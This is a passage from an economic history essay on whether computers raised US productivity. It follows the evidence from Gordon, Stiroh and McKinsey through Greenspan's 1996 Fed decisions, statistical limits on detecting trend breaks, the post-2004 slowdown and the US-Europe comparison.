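| Points a year, end of 1995 to end of 1999 | Business outside farming | Excluding durable manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 2.82 | 2.05 |
| Temporary effect of the boom | 0.54 | 0.62 |
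| Trend growth | 2.28 | 1.43 |
| Trend growth, 1972–95 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| Increase in trend growth | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| – from price measurement and labour quality | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| – from capital deepening | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| – from total factor productivity in making computers and their chips | 0.29 | – |
| – from other total factor productivity | 0.00 | −0.28 |

The first column leaves no increase in total factor productivity growth for the businesses that only used computers. The second column shows that the trend in this growth had fallen outside durable manufacturing, which makes long-lasting goods such as computers, cars and machinery. The businesses outside durable manufacturing made up 88% of the economy and had most of the computers. Gordon reasoned that either they had become worse at innovating or their extra computers had earned almost nothing.

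Gordon's result for the 88% of the economy outside durable manufacturing depends heavily on his adjustment for the boom. Without it, labour productivity growth there would have risen by 0.86 points instead of 0.24, and total factor productivity growth would have risen by 0.34 points instead of falling by 0.28. Gordon found no temporary effect in manufacturing, so he assigned all of the boom's effect to the rest of the economy. He also assumed, plausibly but without measuring it, that capital deepening had increased as much there as in business as a whole. His estimate of the boom's effect changed by only about 0.1 points when he varied his assumptions about unemployment, but nobody could check it properly until the boom ended.

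Gordon also tried to explain why computers had done so little for the businesses that used them. He argued that much of what the internet offered was information people could already get elsewhere, such as airline timetables. Online shops often duplicated mail-order catalogues, which retailers still had to print and post. Companies built websites to defend their market share, and their employees used fast office connections to shop and trade shares. He agreed with Triplett that people had already found the best uses for computers, and rejected David's view that the largest gains would come late. Oliner and Sichel also thought the internet had contributed little so far. They took a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales in 1999 and assumed that selling online saved 10% of costs. That implied savings of about $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, this amounted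 to less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

Gordon's results contradict the other two studies less than they seem to. All three studies attributed much of the increase in labour productivity growth to IT. They disagreed about how much of the increase would last and whether computers had raised total factor productivity in the businesses that used them.

Bosworth and Triplett (2000), in *What's New About the New Economy?*, explained why a lack of spillovers would not make computers a failure. They describe a factory that assembled machine tools on the third floor and had more trouble getting them downstairs as the machines got bigger. Someone then suggested sending the materials up and finishing the machines on the ground floor. If a consultant had charged the full value of this idea, the factory would have paid for its gain and total factor productivity would not have risen. If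 an employee had suggested it for no extra pay, total factor productivity would have risen. Likewise, computers that cost as much as they are worth raise output per worker but not total factor productivity. Bosworth and Triplett thought the evidence, though not conclusive, was against IT use having caused the rise in total factor productivity. They described the effect of IT as "not so much 'new' as it is larger than before".

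### Did the heavy users of IT improve more?

Newer industry data soon allowed a better test of Gordon's claim that the gains were confined to manufacturing. In *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, Stiroh (2001) found that many industries had improved after 1995, and that those that made IT or used it most intensively had improved most. The heavy users included wholesale and retail trade, which Gordon had placed in the unproductive 88%.

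Stiroh sorted industries by how much IT they already had in 1995. An industry that grew quickly in 1998 could have used its profits to buy computers, but that growth could not have changed what it owned in 1995. He then compared how much productivity growth changed in each group. For example, if growth rose from 1% to 3% among heavy IT users and from 1% to 1.5% among light users, the heavy users gained an extra 1.5 percentage points. A national boom that raised growth equally in all industries would not affect this difference.

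In the full version of his study, *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002), Stiroh traced virtually all of the national acceleration in productivity to industries that produced IT or used it intensively. The other industries made no net contribution. This was strong evidence against the idea that only manufacturers had gained. But Stiroh mainly compared labour productivity, which rises when workers get more equipment, so his results do not show that computers produced spillovers. Heavy users might also have gained because they had better managers or faced stronger competition.

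The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, put more weight on competition in its October 2001 study of American productivity growth. Solow chaired the study's academic advisory committee. McKinsey divided the economy into 59 sectors and found that six accounted for almost all of the net acceleration: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. Gains and losses in the other 53 sectors roughly cancelled out, so the result is consistent with Stiroh's finding that many industries improved.

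Walmart was McKinsey's best-known example. It had large stores, efficient warehouses and electronic links to its suppliers, and was much more productive than other general retailers. In the late 1990s its competitors copied its methods to avoid losing more customers, so productivity rose across the industry. Computers were part of those methods, but Walmart had been using many of them for years. Hotels and retail banks had also spent heavily on IT, but their productivity growth did not speed up. McKinsey concluded that IT was only one of several causes, and that competition and better management mattered more in most of the six sectors.

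Retail fits the theory that computers need complementary investment, since Walmart's competitors had to change how they worked as well as what they bought. That also makes it harder to determine how much growth computers caused. If a retailer needs both a computer system and a new way of running its warehouses, neither alone accounts for the whole gain.

### The 2001 recession

In a comment on Jorgenson and Stiroh's paper, Sichel had predicted that economists might not be able to separate the lasting gains from the temporary ones until after the next recession. That recession began in March 2001, when technology shares had already collapsed and businesses were cutting back sharply on IT. By 2002 unemployment had risen to 6%, according to UNU-WIDER's *Productivity, IT, and the New Economy*, but productivity growth had held up remarkably well.

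Output per hour rose 2% over the four quarters of 2001, which Oliner and Sichel noted was much more than usual in a recession. Under Gordon's rule, if output grew 3 percentage points less than its trend that year, output per hour should have grown roughly 0.75 points less than its own trend. That means growth of about 0.7% with the old trend of 1.47%, or about 1.5% with Gordon's new trend of 2.28%. The actual figure was higher than both, but much closer to the second.

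The recession was therefore strong evidence against the view that the boom had caused the whole revival. It was weaker evidence against Gordon's view, since he had attributed only about 40% of the acceleration to the boom and had already accepted a higher trend. One year of good figures also could not show how long the higher trend would last.

Oliner and Sichel also extended their growth accounting through 2001 and again found that IT was central to the acceleration. They cited work by Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Matthew Shapiro, who allowed for the cost of installing new equipment and for changes in how hard firms worked their staff and machines, and still found broadly the same picture of the 1990s.

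### Who changed their minds?

Solow conceded in March 2000, about a month after Oliner and Sichel's paper appeared. He told Uchitelle, the reporter who had called computers a disappointment in 1996, that computers could now be seen in the productivity statistics. By then, national productivity figures had been good for four years. In his comment on Jorgenson and Stiroh that spring, Sichel judged that economists largely agreed that IT was a key driver of the acceleration, but not on how much of it was permanent.

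Stiroh found in 1998, and again with Jorgenson in 2000, that businesses using computers mostly substituted them for other inputs and showed little sign of wider gains. But in 2001, using industry data from the late 1990s, he concluded that IT use had played a large part in the productivity revival. In March 2002, in *Measuring Information Technology and Productivity in the New Economy*, he described IT's key role as the "emerging consensus" (Stiroh, 2002).

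In June 1999, Gordon argued that computer manufacturing accounted for the entire increase in trend productivity growth. That October, revisions to the national accounts raised his estimate of the increase, and computer manufacturing could no longer account for all of it. He then treated durable manufacturing as a whole, not just computer manufacturing, as the exception to the paradox. In June 2000, in *Was the Economy of the 1990s a New One?* (Gordon 2000), he told the Senate Budget Committee that Solow had admitted the paradox was obsolete, but that it "survives intact for most of the economy".

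Productivity grew even faster in 2002 and 2003, although investment in IT had slumped. In his 2003 paper *Exploding Productivity Growth*, Gordon attributed this partly to companies cutting costs unusually hard after their profits collapsed. But he also thought they were getting delayed benefits from the reorganisation and training that accompanied their computer purchases in the late 1990s. Three years earlier, he had rejected David's argument that the gains from computers would arrive late.

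## Why did agreement take more than a decade?

Solow made his remark in 1987 and withdrew it in 2000. Until about 1995, computers added too little to growth for anyone to see the effect in the national figures. Productivity grew faster from 1995 to about 2000, but the first published figures did not show the change, and economists then needed several more years of faster growth to tell it from an ordinary upswing.

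In the first stage, anecdotes about computers suggested much larger productivity gains than the statistics showed. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) examines transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, the group of Federal Reserve officials that sets US interest rates. In 1984 Frank Morris, president of the Boston Fed, told the committee that firms expected "extraordinarily high productivity" from their new equipment. The Fed's staff economists kept their estimate of trend productivity growth, the average rate apart from temporary swings, at about 1¼% a year as late as November 1989. That was close to the 1980s average of 1.4% in figures available in 2010.

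That experience made the staff harder to convince the next time. In August 1992 Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, asked whether their latest estimate of 1% might be too low. They answered that many people had overestimated the improvement after the recession of the early 1980s and had been disappointed.

### The figures people saw at the time

Real-time data are the figures available at a given date, before later revisions. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the official figures for output per hour as they stood each January. The table shows how the figure for 1996 changed, next to three forecasts of long-run productivity growth from the same months. Two come from government bodies, the Congressional Budget Office and the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and the third is the average from a survey of professional forecasters.

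| Start of | Growth in 1996, as then published | Budget Office forecast | Council forecast | Survey forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | – | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1997 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Economists now count 1996 as the first full year of the revival, but in January 1997 productivity growth for that year appeared to be only 0.7%. That figure included a guess for the last quarter, because statisticians had not yet published the data. The first estimates also got the direction of change wrong. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), they showed growth over four quarters falling from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later.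 The revised figures show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%.

Recent revisions had also lowered estimates of productivity growth. In January 1995, the official rate for 1994 was a healthy 2.2%. A year later, after statisticians had changed how they combined the quantities of different goods, it was 0.5%. An economist who had announced a productivity revival in early 1995 would have had to retract the claim, and would have had good reason to be careful about making it again.

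The forecasts changed most between the start of 1999 and the start of 2000, because of new data and the overhaul of the national accounts in late 1999, which reclassified software as investment. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) shows that the estimate of average growth between 1989 and 1995 rose from 0.89% a year in September 1996 to 1.40% by February 2000. Part of the rise in the forecasts therefore came from a new way of measuring growth, which raised the figures for the slow years as well. Edge and colleagues cite a government analysis that the new methods added 0.4 percentage points a year to output growth in 1987–94 but only 0.2 points in 1995–98, which made the revival look a little smaller.

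### How many years does a new trend take to show?

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that better data would not have ended the argument quickly.

Suppose someone is comparing two possibilities: that productivity growth still has its old trend m, or that the trend has risen by d points. Yearly growth varies around the trend with a standard deviation of s, so about two-thirds of years fall within s points of it. Each new growth figure x then changes the log-odds of the new trend (the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour) by:

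change in log-odds = d × (x − m − d/2) ÷ s²

A year in which growth falls halfway between the two trends doesn't change the odds that the trend has risen. If it has risen, growth averages m + d, so a year of average growth adds d²/(2s²) to the natural log of those odds.

After 1995 the trend rose by roughly one point, so d = 1. The official figures as of January 2004 give an s of about 1.1 points, both within 1990–95 and within 1996–2003. Some earlier versions of the figures were more erratic, so 1.2 is a reasonable value for people working with the data of the time. An average year then adds 1 ÷ 2.88 = 0.35 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.4.

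Someone who starts at 10 to 1 against the new trend and ends at 10 to 1 in favour has multiplied the odds by 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so at 0.35 a year the change takes about 13 years. Going from 3 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour takes about 6 years.

| Rise in the trend | From 10 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour | From 3 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | about 330 years | about 160 years |
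| 1 point | about 13 years | about 6 years |
| 3 points | about 18 months | about 8 months |

The first row covers the years before 1995, when computers added about 0.2 points a year by Oliner and Sichel's estimate. It would have taken longer than a lifetime to determine from national figures whether that contribution was real. The time needed is inversely proportional to the square of d, the rise in the trend, so tripling d cuts the time to a ninth.

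The calculation assumes that people know the old trend, the size of the possible rise and when it would have begun. It also assumes that the figures are accurate, that yearly swings follow a normal distribution and that one year's swing is independent of the next. Real observers have none of these advantages, and a boom can lift productivity for several years running, so the true wait is usually longer. But the calculation uses only the productivity figures, and other evidence can shorten the wait. The result also depends on s. A value of 1.1 would reduce the 13 years to 11.

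The next table applies the same formula to the figures people actually had, comparing an old trend of 1.5% with a new trend of 2.5% starting in 1996.

| January | Growth in each year from 1996, as then published (%) | Odds multiplied by | Someone who began at 10 to 1 against is now at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 25 to 1 against |
| 1998 | 1.3, 1.9 | 0.6 | 17 to 1 against |
| 1999 | 2.5, 1.4, 2.1 | 1.0 | 10 to 1 against |
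| 2000 | 2.7, 1.9, 2.8, 2.8 | 4.6 | 2 to 1 against |
| 2001 | 2.5, 1.8, 2.7, 2.9, 4.4 | 20 | 2 to 1 in favour |
| 2004 | 2.5, 1.6, 2.6, 2.7, 2.8, 2.2, 4.8, 4.2 | 170 | 17 to 1 in favour |

For three years a sceptic had no reason to reconsider based on the published figures, and then the figures changed quickly. The odds depend on which trends are compared. In 1999 the data still put the old trend nearer 1.1%, and comparing that with 2.1% would have multiplied the odds in favour of the higher trend by 2.3 that January instead of 1.0. A sceptic who started at 10 to 1 against would still have been at more than 4 to 1 against.

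The 4.4% figure for 2000 was also far too high, and statisticians later cut it to 2.8%. With the January 2004 figures, the five years from 1996 to 2000 multiply the odds by only 4.6. Some of the people who changed their minds in early 2001 were therefore right partly by luck.

### Research on detecting a change of trend

Economists have formal tests for a trend break, a lasting change in the average growth rate. Hansen (2001) reviewed them in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* and applied them to labour productivity in durable manufacturing. Researchers don't know the date of a break in advance, and if they try every possible date and pick the most striking one, chance alone will often produce an apparent break. So a test that searches for the date requires a difference of about three standard errors, while a test for a break at a known date usually requires about two. If average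 growth rises by one percentage point, yearly noise is 1.2 points and the old trend is already well established, it takes about 6 years of new data to reach two standard errors and about 13 to reach three.

Edge and colleagues ran such a test on the data through 2003. For nonfarm business, the evidence of a break fell short of the usual standard, because a result that strong would turn up about one time in ten even if the trend had never changed. The evidence was much stronger when farming was included, at about one time in a hundred. Their test was poorly suited to the period because it looked for a single break, while growth had slowed in the 1970s and then recovered.

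They also studied how forecasters learn. A simple rule matched the published forecasts closely:

new estimate of the trend = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 1.3% and productivity grows 2.5%, the new estimate is 1.3 + 0.115 × 1.2 = 1.44%. The estimate closes 11.5% of the remaining gap each year, so forecasters recognise half of a lasting change in just under six years and 90% of it in about 19. The rule reproduced the small dip in the forecasts in 1997 only when Edge and colleagues used the data available at the time. With revised data, it produces a steady rise through the late 1990s, which doesn't match the actual forecasts.

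Economists were about as slow to recognize the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers put trend productivity growth at 2.8% in 1971, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, six years after the slowdown began. Reluctance to credit computers can't explain that delay, so noisy data is a better explanation for much of the later delay too.

James Kahn and Robert Rich looked for a faster way to detect a change in the productivity trend. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), they found that productivity data alone gave too little evidence of one. They added real hourly pay and consumer spending per hour of work, which should grow at the same rate as productivity in the long run. Pay and spending have their own temporary swings, but if all three series speed up together, a common cause is more likely. Their model assumes that the economy is in either a high-growth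 or a low-growth state and estimates the probability of each.

*Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, published in 2006, ran this model on the data available each August. The probability of high growth rose distinctly in 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as with full hindsight. The model dates the change to 1997, so it took about two years to detect it, or more than three counting from the end of 1995, when most economists now think the revival began.

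However, Kahn and Rich built the model after the revival, when they already knew there was a change to find. A model that reacts quickly to real changes will also raise some false alarms, and this one has. In the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), they reported that several early signs of a new trend had proved illusory, mostly around major economic turning points such as the recession of 2007–09.

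A similar model that leaves out pay and spending does less well. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) describes a test using only data up to 1997. The probability of high growth was rising by then, more for labour productivity than for total factor productivity, but high growth was still far from certain. The test used revised data, so the evidence available at the time would have been even less clear.

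According to the New York Fed (2006), economists widely accepted that productivity was on a new, faster trend only in 2001, when it kept growing during a recession. That was about five years after the trend changed, while a strong sceptic would need 13 years on average to be convinced by productivity figures alone. By 2001, economists also had growth accounting and industry studies that tied the faster growth to computers, so they had a reason to expect it to last.

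### Greenspan and the 1996 decision

Greenspan acted on a productivity revival years before the figures showed one. In 1996 unemployment was falling, and the usual response would have been to raise interest rates before inflation picked up. Productivity mattered to that decision because it affects how much of a pay rise ends up in prices. If hourly pay rises 4% and output per hour rises 1%, the labour cost of each product rises about 3%. If output per hour rises 3% instead, that cost rises only about 1%, and firms have less reason to raise prices.

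In December 1995 he told the committee that computers and software were changing business on a scale seen perhaps once in 50 or 100 years. He said the gains were hard to find in the statistics mainly because "the data are lousy". He called this a hypothesis and thought it would take five to ten years to be sure of it, which is about as long as economists took to agree.

He also asked the Fed's staff to examine decades of productivity figures, Fortune (2026) recounts. The resulting study, by Larry Slifman and Carol Corrado, broke the national figures down by type of business and found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades. This category includes many small law firms, medical practices and shops. It was hard to believe that these businesses had become less efficient every year for 20 years and survived. But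 Anderson and Kliesen note that the study also found no acceleration in productivity.

Those two findings bear on different questions. As in the dispute over the slowdown after 1973, an error of the same size every year could not hide a change in growth. Slifman and Corrado gave Greenspan good reason to doubt that the official growth rate was accurate, but little reason to think that growth had risen.

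Those who wanted to raise interest rates had a reasonable case. The Fed's staff estimated that inflation would start to rise if unemployment fell below 5.5 to 6%, and by mid-1996 unemployment was dropping below that range. The St. Louis Fed reports that a "substantial minority" of the committee wanted higher rates in the second half of the year. At the 24 September meeting, Greenspan persuaded his colleagues to leave the rate at 5.25%. The written version of Slifman and Corrado's *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs* (1996) is dated 18 November, so the committee can have known at most its preliminary results when it met.

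The staff remained unconvinced. In February 1997 they lowered their estimate of trend growth from 1.1% to 0.9%, even after a strong quarter for productivity. In May they raised it to 1.2% but still thought a surge in demand could explain the recent gains.

Greenspan had a better argument than the one about services, based on profits and prices. It relies on an accounting identity:

productivity growth = growth of hourly pay − growth of prices − growth of labour's share of income

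If pay rises 4% a year, prices rise 1.5%, and workers' share of income stays the same, productivity must be growing 2.5%. If workers' share is shrinking by 0.5% a year because profits are taking more, productivity must be growing 3%. In March 1997 Greenspan used similar reasoning to argue that productivity in companies outside finance must be growing about as fast as pay, because their labour costs per unit of output were flat and their profits were strong. In May he said that pay data implied productivity growth of about 3% over the previous year.

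This reasoning avoids the official estimates of output, which were the weakest part of the data. It also uses some of the same information as Kahn and Rich's model, which later detected the change sooner than productivity figures could. But it does not distinguish a new trend from a boom, since profits and productivity both tend to rise when business is good. The staff made this point, and in 1997 Greenspan had no decisive answer to it.

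### Was he right for the right reasons?

Greenspan was right that productivity growth had risen, though only some of his reasons were good. Inflation excluding food and energy fell slowly through 1996 and 1997, even as unemployment fell to 4.7%.

He had been making the claim for years. In March 1993 he told the committee that productivity was picking up and that he suspected the gain was "basically real". Figures from January 2004 show that productivity grew only 0.5% in 1993 and 1.3% in 1994. Someone who expects a revival and distrusts any figures that fail to show one will be right if a revival eventually comes, but would have believed the same thing without one. The business stories he relied on also closely resembled those that had misled committee members in the 1980s.

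The revisions that later supported him corrected recent data, not the decades of mismeasured services he had stressed most. Between January 1997 and January 1999, statisticians raised the growth rate for 1996 from 0.7% to 2.5% but barely changed the figures for 1990–94. Correcting the services data would have raised growth in the earlier years too.

Greenspan's second explanation for low inflation was that workers were too worried about losing their jobs to press for higher pay. In February 1999 he told the committee that this fear had, if anything, eased and could no longer explain why pay growth was steady while unemployment was low. Cheap imports were also helping to hold prices down. Low inflation was therefore weaker evidence for a productivity revival than it looked.

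Greenspan needed less evidence to hold interest rates steady than to conclude that productivity growth had revived. The committee met about every six weeks and could raise rates later if inflation picked up, so holding them steady was reasonable even for someone who gave the revival only an even chance. The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point in March 1997. The St. Louis Fed describes the Fed's policy from 1996 to 1998 as relatively tight, because inflation was falling and the Fed did not lower rates to match.

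By 1999 the committee mostly argued about how far the trend had risen. Laurence Meyer, one of the Fed's governors, said in May that the case for a higher trend had become more compelling, but he found the staff's new estimate of 2¼% "too aggressive". Outside the Fed, some economists still doubted that there was a new trend. In a September 1999 paper for the Shadow Open Market Committee, a group that critiques the Fed's decisions, Charles Plosser objected that the gains were confined to too few industries. The Fed's staff then overestimated the trend, raising their estimate to 3½% in August 2000. By the end of 2001 they projected trend growth of about 2% for that year and 1½% for the next.

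Faster productivity growth did not keep interest rates down permanently, either. Furman (2026), in *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*, points out that the Fed raised rates in June 1999, a month after Greenspan gave a speech crediting productivity with holding down inflation. Demand can grow before the extra output arrives, because households that expect higher incomes spend more and firms that expect higher returns invest more. Core inflation rose by about half a percentage point over the following year.

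## What did the late 1990s leave unsettled?

The claim that the computer productivity paradox was resolved by about 2000 can mean that productivity growth had picked up, that IT had caused the pickup, or that the faster growth would last. Only the first was firmly settled. Most economists credited IT with a large part of the pickup, but some still questioned how large. Nobody knew how long the faster growth would last, and the years after 2000 made that harder to judge.

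### Faster growth with less help from computers

Productivity growth rose after 2000, even though businesses cut their IT investment sharply and many analysts expected it to fall as a result. In *Explaining a Productive Decade*, Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) found that output per hour had grown about 1.5% a year in 1973–95, about 2.5% in the second half of the 1990s and more than 2.8% from 2000 to 2006.

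IT again explained the first increase well, since using it and making it together more than accounted for the increase. After 2000 both contributions shrank. Growth still rose by another 0.35 points, mainly because total factor productivity growth in the rest of business was about 0.75 points a year higher than before. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain, so this result did not show what caused the improvement.

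Productivity growth after 2000 may have been a delayed benefit of the computers companies bought in the late 1990s. If so, productivity should have risen most in industries with a lot of IT. Oliner and colleagues found that pattern in the 1990s but not after 2000. This counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because new methods that began with computers could have spread to industries that owned few of them.

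Cost-cutting fitted the industry data better. Industries whose profits fell most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the early 2000s, which supports Gordon's view that companies were under unusual pressure to cut costs. Gains from cost-cutting were unlikely to continue, because a company can't remove the same surplus staff every year.

The business cycle might also have distorted the figures. Installing equipment takes staff away from their normal work, and Oliner and colleagues estimated the effect on productivity growth as:

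effect of installation = −0.035 × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

If investment grows 10% and capital grows 4%, productivity growth is about 0.2 percentage points lower. The investment slump after 2000 removed this effect, but companies also shortened the workweek and used their equipment less, which roughly offset the gain in productivity growth.

Finally, a drop in spending on training and new procedures could have raised measured productivity, as the J-curve predicts. Oliner and colleagues found that counting this intangible investment made growth look better in 1995–2000 and less impressive afterwards. However, they had no direct data on it. They inferred it from IT capital, using this formula:

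growth of intangible capital = growth of IT capital + σ × (growth of IT's user cost − growth of intangible capital's user cost)

The user cost is the cost of using the capital for a year, and σ measures how readily companies substitute one kind of capital for the other. When σ is 1, if IT capital grows 10% while its user cost falls 5% relative to that of intangible capital, then intangible capital grows 5%. A slump in IT therefore tends to produce an estimated slump in intangible investment, whether or not companies cut back on training and reorganisation.

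### The slowdown after 2004

In 2008 Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh forecast that American labour productivity would grow 2.4% a year over the next decade. It had grown about as fast in 2000–06 as in the late 1990s, so they had some reason to expect fast growth to last. But according to official figures, productivity in business outside farming grew only about 1.4% a year from 2009 to 2018. Over ten years, that shortfall leaves output per hour about 9% below the forecast.

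Oliner and colleagues had made a more cautious forecast in 2007. Their central estimate of trend growth was 2¼%, with a range of 1¼% to 3¼%, and the outcome was just inside that range. The range was wide enough to include both a continuing revival and a return to the slow growth of 1973–95.

Growth had already begun to slow when both groups made their forecasts. Murray found that labour productivity growth in American business fell from 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2004–15. Manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade accounted for more than 80% of the slowdown. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that total factor productivity in wholesale and retail trade stopped growing.

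| Industry | Contribution to total factor productivity growth, 1997–2005, points a year | Contribution, 2005–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronic products | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Retail trade | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Wholesale trade | 0.18 | −0.01 |

Retail and wholesale trade had been the best examples of industries that gained from using IT. John Fernald's *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014) locates the slowdown in industries that made IT or used it intensively. Fernald interprets the slowdown as a return to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains from IT. On this reading, growth faded in the same industries where it had appeared, which is evidence that IT caused the revival and that the boost was temporary.

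The date of the slowdown matters because a slowdown that began with the financial crisis may be weak evidence about computers. DeLong (2014) argued that Fernald's own estimates showed potential output growing 3.2% a year from early 2003 to the end of 2007, and slowing to 1.45% only after that. But potential output also depends on how many hours people can work. Output per hour grew only 1.1% in 2006 and 1.7% in 2007, after averaging 3.7% growth a year in 2002–04. Fernald's earlier date therefore fits labour productivity better.

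The new trend was still hard to recognise at the time. Suppose an observer compared a productivity growth trend of 3.2% with a slower one of 1.3% starting in 2005, with yearly swings that had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Applied to the figures through 2008, as later revised, the log-odds formula multiplies the odds of the slower trend by about 95. Productivity then grew 3.6% in 2009 and 3.4% in 2010, after businesses had laid off millions of workers. Those two years cut the multiplier to less than 2, but by the end of 2012 it was above 500. An observer who changed their mind with each new figure would have accepted the slowdown, doubted it and accepted it again within four years.

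Even then, people disagreed about what would come next. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) answered no to the question in their title, *Is the information technology revolution over?*, but admitted that the evidence was far from conclusive. They found that IT still contributed significantly to productivity growth, but no longer boosted it as much as in 1995–2004. Their baseline projection was growth of about 1¾% a year, but it averaged only about 1% in the five years from 2014.

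In *Will history repeat itself?*, Chad Syverson pointed out that productivity growth had also slowed partway through electrification and then accelerated again. This showed that a slowdown did not have to mean IT's gains were over, but one earlier case could not show that another acceleration was coming. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf found little evidence that measurement errors had caused the IT-era slowdown, so such errors did not justify the more optimistic forecasts either.

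### A second look at manufacturing

A more serious challenge concerned the 1990s themselves. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, asked whether the manufacturing industries that invested most heavily in computers had really improved more than others. They used data on 387 industries from 1980 to 2009 and this equation:

log(outcome) = industry effect + year effect + β for that year × IT intensity + error

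IT intensity was the share of an industry's investment that went into computers, averaged over 1977–2007. The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, and the year effect removes anything that affected all of them equally. The β for each year measures how much more the outcome had grown since 1980 in industries with higher IT intensity. For productivity, the outcome was real shipments per worker.

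Industries that used IT more intensively had faster growth in output per worker, but almost all of the difference came from the industries that made computers. With those included, an industry whose IT intensity was one standard deviation higher gained about an extra 10% per decade. In the other 359 industries, heavy IT investors gained at most a few percent more in the late 1990s, and that advantage had disappeared by 2009.

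Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether they had used the wrong measure of IT. Computer investment from 1977 and 1982 predicted productivity gains in the 1990s better than more recent investment did, which fits the idea that computers take time to raise productivity. But none of the computer measures predicted gains in the 2000s. The researchers also used surveys from 1988 and 1993 on 17 advanced technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Productivity grew faster in the 1980s and 1990s in industries that used more of these technologies, but their advantage stopped growing after 1999.

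The output of the industries that used computers heavily was more puzzling. It began to fall relative to other industries' output in the 1990s, just when computers were supposed to be producing benefits. If computers had made production cheaper, these industries should have cut prices and sold more. Their employment fell even faster than their output, which raised output per worker. For example, if an industry's output falls from 100 to 90 while its workforce falls from 100 to 85, output per worker rises about 6% even though the industry is shrinking.

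The industries' measured real output and their sales in current money both fell, and neither of the obvious explanations accounts for both declines. Price indexes that miss improvements in quality could make real output appear to fall, but they would not reduce sales in current money. Sales could fall if customers buy little more when prices drop, but that would not reduce real output. The study does not establish why the industries shrank. If foreign competition closed their least productive factories, for instance, output per worker would have risen without any help from computers.

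Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that earlier announcements that the paradox was over "may have been premature". They acknowledged that computers might have transformed businesses outside manufacturing, or improved all industries at once. Their method could not detect a gain that all industries shared, because the year effect would absorb it. Their results also don't directly cover retail and wholesale trade, where much of the productivity revival took place. But Stiroh had found gains among heavy IT users within manufacturing, and the new study suggests those gains were small and brief.

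### Why did Europe have no revival?

European companies could buy the same computers at similar prices, yet Europe's productivity growth slowed. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, cite estimates that output per hour grew as follows:

| | 1980–95 | 1995–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3% a year | 2.2% a year |
| Europe | 2.3% a year | 1.4% a year |

Productivity had grown about as much among Europe's IT makers as among America's. The difference was mainly in industries that used IT intensively, such as retail, wholesale and finance. Part of Europe's slowdown may also have come from labour market reforms that brought less skilled workers into jobs. Europe also had less IT per hour of work than the United States, and that gap did not narrow, so the comparison was not between two economies with the same equipment.

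Some economists credited America's stronger competition, lighter regulation and larger market. Bloom and colleagues thought American management might matter more, and tested this by studying American-owned companies in Europe. These companies faced European regulations and markets, so any advantage they had could not come simply from being in the United States.

Bloom and colleagues studied more than 11,000 British workplaces and found that American-owned ones got more output from their IT than those owned by other multinationals. When an American company took over a British workplace, the workplace's IT became more productive, but only after two or three years. They found no similar gain after takeovers by other multinationals, though the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant. They also found no sign that American companies were choosing workplaces that already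 used IT well.

They then surveyed managers, who did not know their answers were being scored, about how their companies hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people. In a sample of 720 firms in seven European countries, having 10% more computers per employee was associated with about 1.2% higher sales per employee in domestic firms and 2.9% in American-owned ones. When the regression controlled for these management practices, the American-owned firms' extra benefit from computers fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the practices explained about half of the difference in productivity growth between the United States and Europe after 1995.

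This is good evidence that buying computers was not enough. It also fits the theory of complementary investment, and the two- or three-year delay after a takeover would make sense if the new owners had to reorganise first. But American management had been distinctive since at least the 1940s, so it could not have caused the 1995 revival by itself. Bloom and colleagues suggested that falling IT prices had suddenly made American management more valuable, and that the revival may have ended because prices fell more slowly after 2005. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel cast some doubt on this explanation for the end of the revival, because they found that the official index may have substantially understated how fast microprocessor prices were still falling.

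### Was the paradox resolved?

National figures support the usual account that IT was central to the rise in productivity growth after 1995. Oliner and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of that rise to making and using IT, even counting the years after 2000, when IT contributed less. After adjusting for installation costs, the workweek and intangible investment, they still concluded that IT had been central.

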